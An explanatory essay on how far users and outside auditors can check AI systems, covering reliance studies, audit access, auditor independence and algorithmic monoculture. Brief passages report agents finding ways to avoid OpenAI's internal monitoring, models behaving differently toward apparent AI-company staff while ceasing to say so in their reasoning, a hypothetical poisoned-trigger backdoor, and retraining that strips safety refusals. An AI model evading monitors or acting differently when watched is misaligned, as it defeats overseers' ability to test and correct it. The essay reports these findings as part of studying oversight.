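If a chatbot fails on 0.05 percent of questions, about nine in ten users who ask it 200 questions will see no failures. By the 3/n rule, 200 answers without a failure rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only failure rates above 1.5 percent, which is 30 times the true rate. A user with such a record therefore cannot distinguish this chatbot from one that fails almost 30 times as often, even though the record feels like proof of safety.

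Her record also contains more errors than she knows of, since users miss many. If the chatbot also makes a lesser mistake in one answer out of 50, she can expect four such mistakes in 200 answers. If she notices one in 20 such mistakes, there is about an 82 percent chance that she will notice none in those 200 answers.

People who stop checking may be learning from experience rather than being lazy. Suppose a check takes two minutes, and one answer in 2,000 contains dangerous advice that would do a patient harm equivalent to losing 100 hours. The expected harm per answer is then equivalent to three minutes, so every check is worthwhile. But if she checks 200 answers, she will spend more than six hours on it and have a nine in ten chance of finding no dangerous advice, which would make the checks seem like a waste of time.

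Kasneci and Kasneci's graph of the debt is a sketch rather than a plot of data, so it doesn't show how fast the debt grows. Older research on automation does support the mechanism. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers handle several tasks in a flight simulation while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers caught about 82 percent of the system's failures when its reliability kept changing, but only about 33 percent when its reliability stayed constant, because they had learned to direct their attention elsewhere.

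Relying on a system may also weaken the skill needed to check it. A 2025 study of four Polish clinics compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the clinics introduced an AI that points out growths. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. If the AI did cause it, those doctors had become worse at catching the growths that the AI misses. The patient faces a milder version of this problem, because if she stops looking up drug interactions, she will know fewer facts to check the system's answers against.

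### What people say and what they do

A survey can find that few people trust AI even when most people act on what it tells them. *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?* (Inie, 2024) uses separate standard questions for whether people trust a machine's outputs and whether they would follow its advice. Answers to the second question are still only people's predictions of their own behavior, which may be wrong.

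In 2025, the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG published one of the largest surveys of trust in AI, covering more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Only 46 percent said they were willing to trust AI systems, while 66 percent said they used AI regularly. Among employees who used it at work, 66 percent had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56 percent had made mistakes in their work because of it. Like Baier's shoppers, a clerk may doubt the software and still send off its summary to meet a deadline. However, the survey didn't measure how often people skipped a check or whether the task called for one. Relying on AI without checking is sensible for some tasks, such as writing a birthday poem.

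Stated trust can also depend on how a system is described. Inie asked more than 450 people in over 30 countries to choose between pairs of fictional systems, such as an app that examines photographs for skin conditions and one that listens to speech for signs of dementia. Each system had four descriptions, two fairly technical and two closer to excited news stories, and the choice of description affected how some people judged the system. One respondent disliked a system because it collected personal data but expected it to be more accurate for the same reason, and a single trust score would not have shown either opinion.

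Records of behaviour avoid some of these problems. In March 2025 the Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults. When Google put an AI summary at the top of its results, they clicked on one of the summary's sources in about 1 percent of visits. The rate was about a quarter in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, where people knew that the task was to find the right answer. In their earlier study, 16 people who were watched while thinking aloud clicked 64 percent of the time. Laboratory studies probably overstate how much people check at home, but the searchers Pew tracked may have had little at stake, and some may have recognised the answer once they saw it.

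Clicks and acceptance rates don't show why someone accepted an answer. Karnatak and colleagues therefore distinguish appropriate reliance from warranted reliance. Two people may both accept a correct answer, one after reading the evidence and the other because the text sounded confident. Both would get the same score in an experiment, but the second person will be just as ready to accept the next answer when it is wrong.

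### Designs that improved judgement

Slowing people down is the most direct way to make them think. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to replace an ingredient in a meal so that it had fewer carbohydrates but a similar flavour, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some people saw the suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to decide for themselves first, wait 30 seconds, or ask for the suggestion. These obstacles reduced the number of bad suggestions people accepted but did not eliminate them. People rated the most effective designs worst, and those who enjoy hard thinking benefited most from the obstacles.

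Another approach is to make the AI's answers easier to check. In experiments published in 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had 731 participants solve mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve but the explanation made the AI's answer easy to verify. They didn't help when checking the answer with the explanation took as much effort as solving the maze. This probably accounts for much of the disagreement among earlier studies, since heatmaps and fluent written explanations seldom give people a quick way to find out that an answer is wrong.

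*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Valerie Chen and colleagues on two kinds of explanation. Explanations that scored each feature of a case encouraged people to agree with the AI even when it was wrong, whereas showing them similar examples improved their decisions. With examples, users can notice that their own case is different.

Lumbroso proposes that an AI agent state, for each important choice, the condition under which it would have chosen otherwise. A coding agent might report that it kept the newer of two files because the older one still referred to something the programmers had removed. Anyone who opens the older file can check that. The agent may have made up the condition, but people can catch this, as they could not if it had reported only that it kept the better file. The proposal is promising but unproven, since Lumbroso supports it with a few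 episodes from his own work and not with an experiment.

A chatbot could apply this by telling the patient that its answer assumes she has no stomach ulcer and would be different if she had one. She can check that assumption without knowing pharmacology. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend showing the exact passage behind a claim, such as the entry in a drug-interaction table, and separating evidence from inference. For decisions with serious consequences, they would also require the person to pause and write a justification in her own words.

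A pause is only worthwhile if it comes before the answers that matter. Thirty seconds before every recipe would teach people to click through without reading, and they would then do the same with the warning about the painkiller. The chatbot would have to detect which questions are dangerous, and someone would have to test whether it does. Its maker may be reluctant to try, because people in the 2021 experiment disliked the designs that kept them from making mistakes, and a company that adds such a step can lose users to a rival that doesn't.

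## Whether outside assessors can check what users cannot

Outside assessment means testing or auditing of a system or its maker by another body. An outside assessor doesn't lose customers by finding that the chatbot skips the warning about the painkiller. The assessor could tell the patient how often the chatbot is wrong and whether its safeguards work, but she would have to trust the assessor. Whether she should do so depends partly on what the maker let the assessor see.

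### What each level of access allows

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four main kinds of access.

| Access | What the assessor gets | What the assessor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to queries | Run test questions and try to provoke failures |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Use that information to guide the search for failures |
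| White-box | The weights, the internal activity and the ability to retrain the model | Search for failures far more efficiently, study how the model works, and look for hidden abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents and the maker's own test results | Trace faults to their causes and see how the maker dealt with them |

The pharmacists who put 3,000 questions to the chatbot had black-box access, which was enough to estimate how often it fails on ordinary questions. But queries are a poor way to find rare failures. Suppose somebody had tampered with the training data so that the chatbot approves any combination of drugs when the question contains a particular misspelt word. The 3,000 questions would almost certainly not include that word, so the chatbot would pass the test.

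White-box access makes the search much faster. To find small changes to a scan that would fool a classifier, an assessor who can only query the classifier can alter one number in the image at a time and watch the output. A colour image 224 pixels square contains 150,528 numbers, so a single step of this search takes about 150,000 queries. An assessor who has the weights can find the effect of every number with one calculation. Text is harder to search this way, because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount. Even so, Casper and colleagues note that researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running white-box searches on openly available models and then trying the resulting attacks on the closed ones.

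An assessor who can retrain a model can find out what it is able to do without its safety training. Makers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but retraining on a small number of harmful examples can undo this almost entirely. A model that refuses every dangerous request in a black-box test may therefore still be dangerous if somebody steals and retrains it, or if the maker lets customers retrain it.

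Casper and colleagues are more optimistic about reading a model's internal activity than later work supports. They suggest that if no classifier could predict from a chatbot's internal activity whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be better evidence that the chatbot doesn't pander to users' politics than any number of sample conversations. But classifiers are unlikely to fail so completely, since in the dead-salmon paper one found usable information even in a random network. And if a classifier does find the user's politics in the model's activity, the assessor still doesn't know whether the model uses that information.

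Documents can reveal problems that no test of the model would. A hospital that had known how Epic defined sepsis would have had good reason to doubt the company's accuracy figure before running the model. The maker's procedures matter too, especially for risks inside the company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, and the research group Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), METR reports that the two groups found several ways an agent could avoid monitoring. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) when the testing began, which nobody could have discovered by asking ChatGPT questions.

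Documents may not describe the system people actually use. For this reason, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least black-box access, which gives concrete evidence about the system and results guaranteed to match how it would behave in practice. That guarantee fails for models that can recognise a test. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko describes an experiment in which the nonprofit Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models answered apparent employees of AI companies more cautiously. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do.

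Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who reports having audited around 30 AI companies, recommends sampling a model's behaviour in ordinary use. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that such samples don't help anyone anticipate new problems. An assessor probably needs both samples and deliberate attacks, since samples show which faults are already affecting users and attacks can find some that haven't yet. Chiodo also wants auditors to have access to staff, and says a million documents are as useless to them as none. He exaggerates, but a short talk with the engineer who ran a test may well be more useful than the file on it.

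Companies worry that assessors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues propose that companies let assessors run programs on a model remotely without copying its weights, or bring them into secure rooms on site, as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities. Financial auditors already handle secrets under contracts and laws that punish disclosure. Remote access is the least settled of these arrangements, because a clever assessor can reconstruct the weights from some outputs that look harmless. But a company's own employees may be a bigger risk than assessors, since rivals regularly try to hire them.

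### Is it the same model?

Assessors can check whether a provider is serving the model it names using only queries, which matters a great deal for adaptive systems. Many firms rent out access to models that another company has published, such as Meta's Llama. Customers see only the model's name, but the firm may have retrained the model or stored its weights less precisely to cut costs. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), the computer scientists Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin developed a statistical test for such changes.

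Comparing two answers is not enough, because a language model picks its words partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time. Gao and colleagues instead collect several answers to each prompt from the published weights and several from the provider. They then measure how alike the answers are, by counting the positions at which two answers match, and calculate

discrepancy = (average similarity of two reference answers) + (average similarity of two provider answers) − 2 × (average similarity of one of each)

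Suppose the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", and similarity is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If the published model says "yes" 70 percent of the time and the provider's version 50 percent, the discrepancy is 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08. The discrepancy between identical models would be zero, apart from chance. To allow for chance, the researchers can compare the published model with itself many times and flag a provider only if its discrepancy is larger than 95 percent of those results.

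With about ten answers per prompt, the test detected the typical alteration 77 percent of the time. Gao and colleagues then ran it on 31 commercial services offering four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven services gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, compared with the one or two expected by chance.

A difference isn't necessarily a fault, and the test doesn't identify its cause. A dishonest provider that recognised the test prompts could also answer them with the real model and use a cheaper one for all other prompts. For a closed model such as the patient's chatbot, outsiders have no published weights to compare against, but they can save answers from the version that an assessor examined and compare later answers with those.

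### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An assessor with excellent access may still prefer not to report bad news to the company that hired it. The strongest evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which required certain plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year trial with 473 of these plants. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers assigned the auditors by lot, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year the auditors' pay also depended on accuracy.

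Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, when 59 percent actually did. A suspicious number of reported readings fell just under the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at once and were more truthful under the new one, so poor skills or equipment alone cannot explain the old reports. Plants under the new arrangement cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

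The trial combined several changes, so it can't show how well random assignment or rechecking would work alone. The two should work better together. If a flattering report brings an auditor $100,000 in future business and a second team rechecks one report in five, the penalty for a false report has to exceed $500,000 to deter it. Random assignment removes most of the $100,000, so a much smaller penalty would be enough.

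The conflict of interest in AI is much the same, since the makers of the most capable models usually choose their assessors. But Gujarat had a legal limit for smoke and a standard way to measure it, so a second team could show that the first was wrong. AI assessments often depend on judgment, so two honest teams may disagree. Random assignment also needs enough assessors, because if only three groups can do the work, each will expect to assess the same company again soon. And the factories in Gujarat knew that the state regulator could punish violations severely, even by closing a plant, while a truthful report about a chatbot will have much less effect if nobody has to act on it.

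### New York's hiring audits

A New York City law, passed in 2021 and first enforced in July 2023, forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, for example, the women's "impact ratio" is 30/40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool.

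For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as an applicant might. They found 18 published audits and 13 of the required notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that replace human judgment or substantially assist it, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools do. An employer with no audit on its website may use no such tool, may have decided that the law doesn't apply, or may be ignoring it, and an applicant can't tell which.

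The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible department had received only two in the two years to June 2025. Few complaints are to be expected, since rejected applicants seldom know that software was involved. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's telephone line for complaints, three quarters of their calls did not reach the right place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17 possible cases.

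The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites New York's law as one that seems too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. Better auditors would not have fixed that, because New York let employers decide whether they needed an auditor at all. Gujarat had a different problem, since auditors there lied about factories that everyone agreed its law covered.

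### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Outside assessment of the most advanced AI companies is still largely voluntary. The most thorough example so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, and held about 15 interviews.

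METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

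Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version, and METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR kept the right to disclose the removals and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

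Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. This is a serious concern, particularly for anyone who wants AI research to slow down, but withholding the information also protects the company's commercial lead. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, tells Krywko that such redactions will be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Amodei had promised that Anthropic would not remove a finding merely for being unfavourable, and METR did publish its main conclusions. But a reader who wants to know whether the answer is nearer 1.3 or 3 must defer to METR, like Hardwig's layperson. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) suggests that Congress obtain the full version, by subpoena if necessary, which would let somebody else check the evidence without publishing it.

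The access was also uneven. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself. In Casper and colleagues' terms, it had unusually good outside-the-box access but no black-box access to the newest models. That may have suited a study of the pace of research, but it would be a poor way to find out whether those models give safe advice. Anthropic also withdrew a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving models and making them safe, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

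The access revealed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote privately. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and allowed that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from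 future models rather than on what current ones had done. The timing doesn't prove that METR's review caused the announcement.

### How independent METR is

METR takes no payment for such work. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

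Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the shared building it works in also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take back any power METR has over it.

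METR's record is better than this suggests. In May METR (2026) published a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It also disclosed how much Anthropic had removed from the November assessment, while admitting that it could lose access if it criticised redactions. Friendly relations evidently haven't prevented METR from disagreeing in public. But Gyges is right about power, as the cancelled check on computing shows. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that the group had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

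On 15 October, while METR was still working on the assessment, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access like an employee's, and that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. This access should make it easier for evaluators to find things out, but it may also make it harder for them to criticise people they see every day. Chiodo imagines them at the Friday staff drinks, and Edwards calls the plan a recipe for "cultural capture". American law partly addresses this problem in financial auditing by requiring the partner who leads a public company's audit to hand over after five years. AI companies change so quickly that a much shorter period might be sensible, if there were enough qualified people to rotate.

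### The dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors who need to interview staff depend on those staff being free to talk. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company says that an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

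The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reports being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and responds that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three also said they feared that the company's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

To judge between the two accounts, an outsider would need to know what the researchers told METR and what OpenAI's rules allowed them to tell it. A company can have good reasons to control who shares its secrets, even with an assessor it invited. But whichever account is right, employees who are unsure of the rules may say less to be safe. It would help to agree in writing, before an assessment starts, what staff may discuss, and to let them speak to the assessor without a manager present. American law already forbids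 company officers to mislead or pressure their financial auditors. An equivalent for AI would also have to protect ordinary employees, since they are the ones who know how the tests went.

### Proposals for independence

Leading AI companies promised independent assessment in the White House accord they signed in September, but Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who may carry it out or what independence requires. One developer could hire a demanding assessor, another could hire a firm that had helped design the safeguards under review, and both would have kept the promise. Desai wants assessors to disclose their business relationships before starting, work to defined criteria and submit to independent quality review. These rules may be sound, but they would probably bring customers to the accredited assurance firm that Desai runs.

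Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many small assessors could become financially dependent on the companies they assess. The policy organisation interface wants the EU's AI Office to accredit assessors, and it wants public grants and competitions to help create enough of them.

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes the arrangement closest to the one in Gujarat. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, pay them with fees collected from AI companies, and decide which auditor examines which company. The federation prefers this to testing by a government agency because it expects recent Supreme Court decisions to weaken agencies' independence and expertise. The Gujarat trial is good evidence for separating auditors from the companies they judge, but the plan's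 fees are optional, so a company that expected a bad report could decline to join. Factories in Gujarat could not opt out. The plan also needs something like the second team's measurements, because paying auditors centrally removes their incentive to flatter companies but doesn't show whether they worked carefully.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has instead proposed a standards body funded by the leading AI companies. It would test models that companies volunteer up to 30 days before release. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, objects that this would put the testing inside the institutions being tested. Taylor, who helped set up the US government's own AI testing centre, wants the centre to publish standard tests that anyone can run. Published tests may show adversaries what to evade, but he responds that public standards have earned trust in cryptography.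 The comparison is imperfect because a model, unlike a cipher, can be trained to pass a known test without becoming safer.

Accreditation can't do much until people agree on what competent work looks like, and Krywko notes that no standard yet exists for a rigorous audit of an advanced model. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team. Few organisations could afford such a team. An assessment with a narrow purpose needs fewer people, but readers may mistake it for general approval. For example, METR's finding about the pace of research at Anthropic doesn't help a patient judge a model's advice about painkillers.

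### Reports on models that have already gone

The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) recommends that auditors state which version of a system they examined, along with their methods and assumptions. This is easy and very useful, but it can't keep a report current. METR's work at Anthropic took about 12 weeks from first access to publication. Taylor describes the most advanced AI as coming from a process that ships every six months. If an equally long assessment began on release day, the report would describe the current model for about 14 weeks before the next one replaced it. If the maker updated the model monthly, the version assessed would be two or three updates old when the report came out.

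Assessing a model before release avoids the delay for that version but postpones its release. Retesting helps afterwards, and Desai mentions a new certification for AI agents that includes quarterly tests. If a model changed monthly, quarterly tests would miss two out of three versions. Taylor would rather measure throughout development, as chipmakers do when they check a wafer at each step instead of only at the end. This would be faster, but it requires assessors who stay inside the company, the arrangement that worries Edwards and Chiodo.

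Checking whether a report still applies takes less work. An assessor could save several hundred answers from the version it tested, put the same prompts to the public service each week, and compare the two sets of answers with a test like the one by Gao and colleagues. The patient's own chatbot might still behave differently because of what it has stored about her. But if the answers stopped matching, the pharmacists would know that their error rate might describe a version the company no longer served, even if the name had stayed the same.

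## Whether wide influence on society strengthens the case for regulation

If the chatbot's advice about painkillers got worse overnight, pharmacists who compared its answers every week might notice, but many people could have read the new advice by then. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week. In October 2025, OpenAI claimed that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users.

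Many people also deal with AI without seeking it out. A quarter of American adults call social media their main source of news (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*), and algorithms choose most of what they see there. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 90 percent of American employers use algorithms to screen or rank job applicants, though that figure probably includes simple filters.

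Scale changes the argument for regulation, even though a large audience doesn't make a system worse and a good system does more good when more people use it. A single flaw can affect many decisions that used to go wrong independently. The effects also reach people who never chose the system, such as a voter with no social media account whose government was elected partly by people who use it. Nobody can work out the total effect from their own experience. Scale also makes testing cheaper for each person it protects, since a $1 million test costs one cent per user for a system with 100 million users and $100 for one with 10,000.

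### When two employers make the same mistake

If assessors at two employers each wrongly reject 5 percent of suitable applicants, and their mistakes are independent, a suitable applicant to both has a 0.25 percent chance (0.05 × 0.05) of being wrongly rejected twice. If both employers instead use one system with the same error rate and give it the same information, the chance is 5 percent.

| Among 10,000 suitable applicants | Two separate assessors | One shared system |
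|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections in total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People wrongly rejected at least once | 975 | 500 |
| People wrongly rejected twice | 25 | 500 |

The shared system makes no more mistakes than the separate assessors, and it wrongs fewer people. But it takes away the second chance that would have got most of them hired. A wrongful rejection does limited damage to someone the other employer then hires.

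Real assessors fall somewhere between these two cases. Human recruiters share mistakes too, because a gap in a CV puts many of them off. If the second assessor wrongly rejects 30 percent of the people the first wrongly rejected, the rate of double rejection is 1.5 percent (5 percent × 30 percent), six times the rate for independent mistakes.

### How often different models fail together

Buying AI models from different companies does not ensure that they will make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers that 71 language models gave to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared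 with 13 percent for guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them, which suggests that models' errors may become more alike as the models improve.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 37 models and found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all of them got wrong. In at least one case the models agreed because the test was flawed, so some of this agreement isn't model error.

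The 60 percent figure also can't be used directly in the hiring calculation. It measures how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both fail, but an applicant needs to know how often the second model fails when the first has. Kim, Garg and colleagues came closer to measuring this in a simulation with real CVs, in which each of 20 employers interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3 percent would have got no interviews (0.75^20). When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none, though some of them may have been poor candidates who were rightly rejected.

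Bommasani and colleagues studied the records of 3.4 million people who applied to 156 employers through pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play online games. It reuses a person's results for up to 330 days, so one poor result can affect applications to several employers. On average, the company's models recommended against 41.8 percent of applications. Among people who applied for four positions, 10 percent were not recommended for any, and among those who applied for ten, the figure was 4 percent. If every position had rejected 41.8 percent of applicants at random, these figures would have been about 3 percent and 0.02 percent. After accounting for differences in rejection rates between positions, the researchers still found that more people were rejected from every position they applied for than would be expected by chance.

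In an earlier experiment, used here for comparison, researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Applicants were rejected by every company they applied to about as often as they would be if the companies decided independently. This suggests that the shared supplier matters, but the comparison probably exaggerates how much. The invented applicants were designed to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ, and a weak one will do badly with many employers even if each judges separately. The pymetrics records also don't show which rejections were wrong.

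No rejected applicant could have discovered this from her own letters, and even an audit can miss it if it pools all positions. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. That is above 0.8, the level below which American regulators usually look for problems. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found that the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 by a statistically significant margin in 10.6 percent of positions.

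### Does anyone lose a job?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the worry that a shared algorithm will exclude the same people everywhere is largely mistaken. If three people want two jobs, one of them will not get a job, however the employers rank them. With a shared ranking, the first employer hires the top candidate and the second hires the runner-up, so a rejection from one employer does not mean a rejection from all. A single system may also make discrimination easier to find and remove. Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that several different systems can together draw on more information than one.

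The simulation by Kim, Garg and colleagues supports part of this. When all the employers used one model and each had a single job to fill, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked better, because those the model favoured had several offers to choose from. The employers did worse, because the best candidates were less likely to be hired at all.

This is a good answer about unemployment, but it depends on the number of jobs being fixed, and the number of correct diagnoses or safe answers about painkillers is not. If every bank adopted the same credit model and it wrongly refused 5 percent of good borrowers, those people would have nowhere to borrow, and nobody else would necessarily get a loan in their place. Even in hiring, it matters who goes without a job, because a lasting fault in a shared model can keep the same person out of work for years, while separate faults in different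 models would spread the rejections among more people.

Regulators could require companies to audit each position separately instead of reporting a pooled average, and could require that anyone rejected by a widely used system be assessed again by a different method. Neither rule would force companies to buy different software. If the second method had its own independent 5 percent error rate, wrongful final rejections would fall from 5 percent to 0.25 percent. The evidence on language models suggests that a second model would often be a poor choice for the second assessment.

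### Feeds and political opinion

Shared errors at least have a correct answer to compare with. Influence on political opinion does not, and the experiments on it disagree.

In the largest early experiments, changing people's social media feeds did not measurably change their political attitudes or their hostility to the other side. In 2023 Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, reported on about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users during the 2020 American election. For three months, some of them saw posts in chronological order instead of the algorithm's order. They used the platforms less and saw a different mix of political posts. In another experiment, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut the posts that Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. Critics later pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its ordinary feed around the election,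 so the comparison group may not have seen the usual algorithm.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,256 American users of X during the 2024 campaign. After three days of ordinary use, a browser extension rearranged their feeds for a week. A language model picked out posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic practices. The extension moved these posts far down for some people and added more of them for others.

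Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and those who saw more ended 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with about three years of the recent trend in American polarization. This comparison makes a small change sound large, and the margins of error were wide (0.2 to 4.1 degrees for the warmer group). Still, the two effects were in opposite directions, as we would expect if the posts were the cause.

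A longer trial, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller effect. It tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months with 9,386 desktop users. On average, the rankings reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.03 standard deviations. They had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

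Gauthier and colleagues compared X's algorithmic feed with its chronological feed. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Among the 1,206 people who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic one moved to the right on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The experiment didn't measurably change which party people supported or how they felt about the other party.

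Nobody would notice their own opinion shifting by 0.12 standard deviations. But if opinions follow a bell curve, the same shift across a population moves about 5 in every 100 people from one side of the middle to the other.

### Why the feed experiments disagree

People in the X study who switched from the algorithm to the time-ordered feed did not move back to the left. A plausible explanation from Gauthier and colleagues is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. If Facebook's algorithm had a similar lasting effect, an experiment that only switched it off would have missed that effect. This would reconcile the X results with the Meta results, but it isn't proven. The people who had chosen the time-ordered feed may have been more open to persuasion, and X in 2023 differed from Facebook in 2020.

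The results on hostility also conflict. Rearranging posts for one week changed how people felt about the other party, but switching X's whole algorithm on or off for seven weeks didn't. The first experiment targeted hostile posts, and people whose feeds ranked those posts lower saw about 91 percent fewer of them than their comparison group did. Switching the whole algorithm affects thousands of posts on all subjects, so the effects on hostility may be too diluted to detect.

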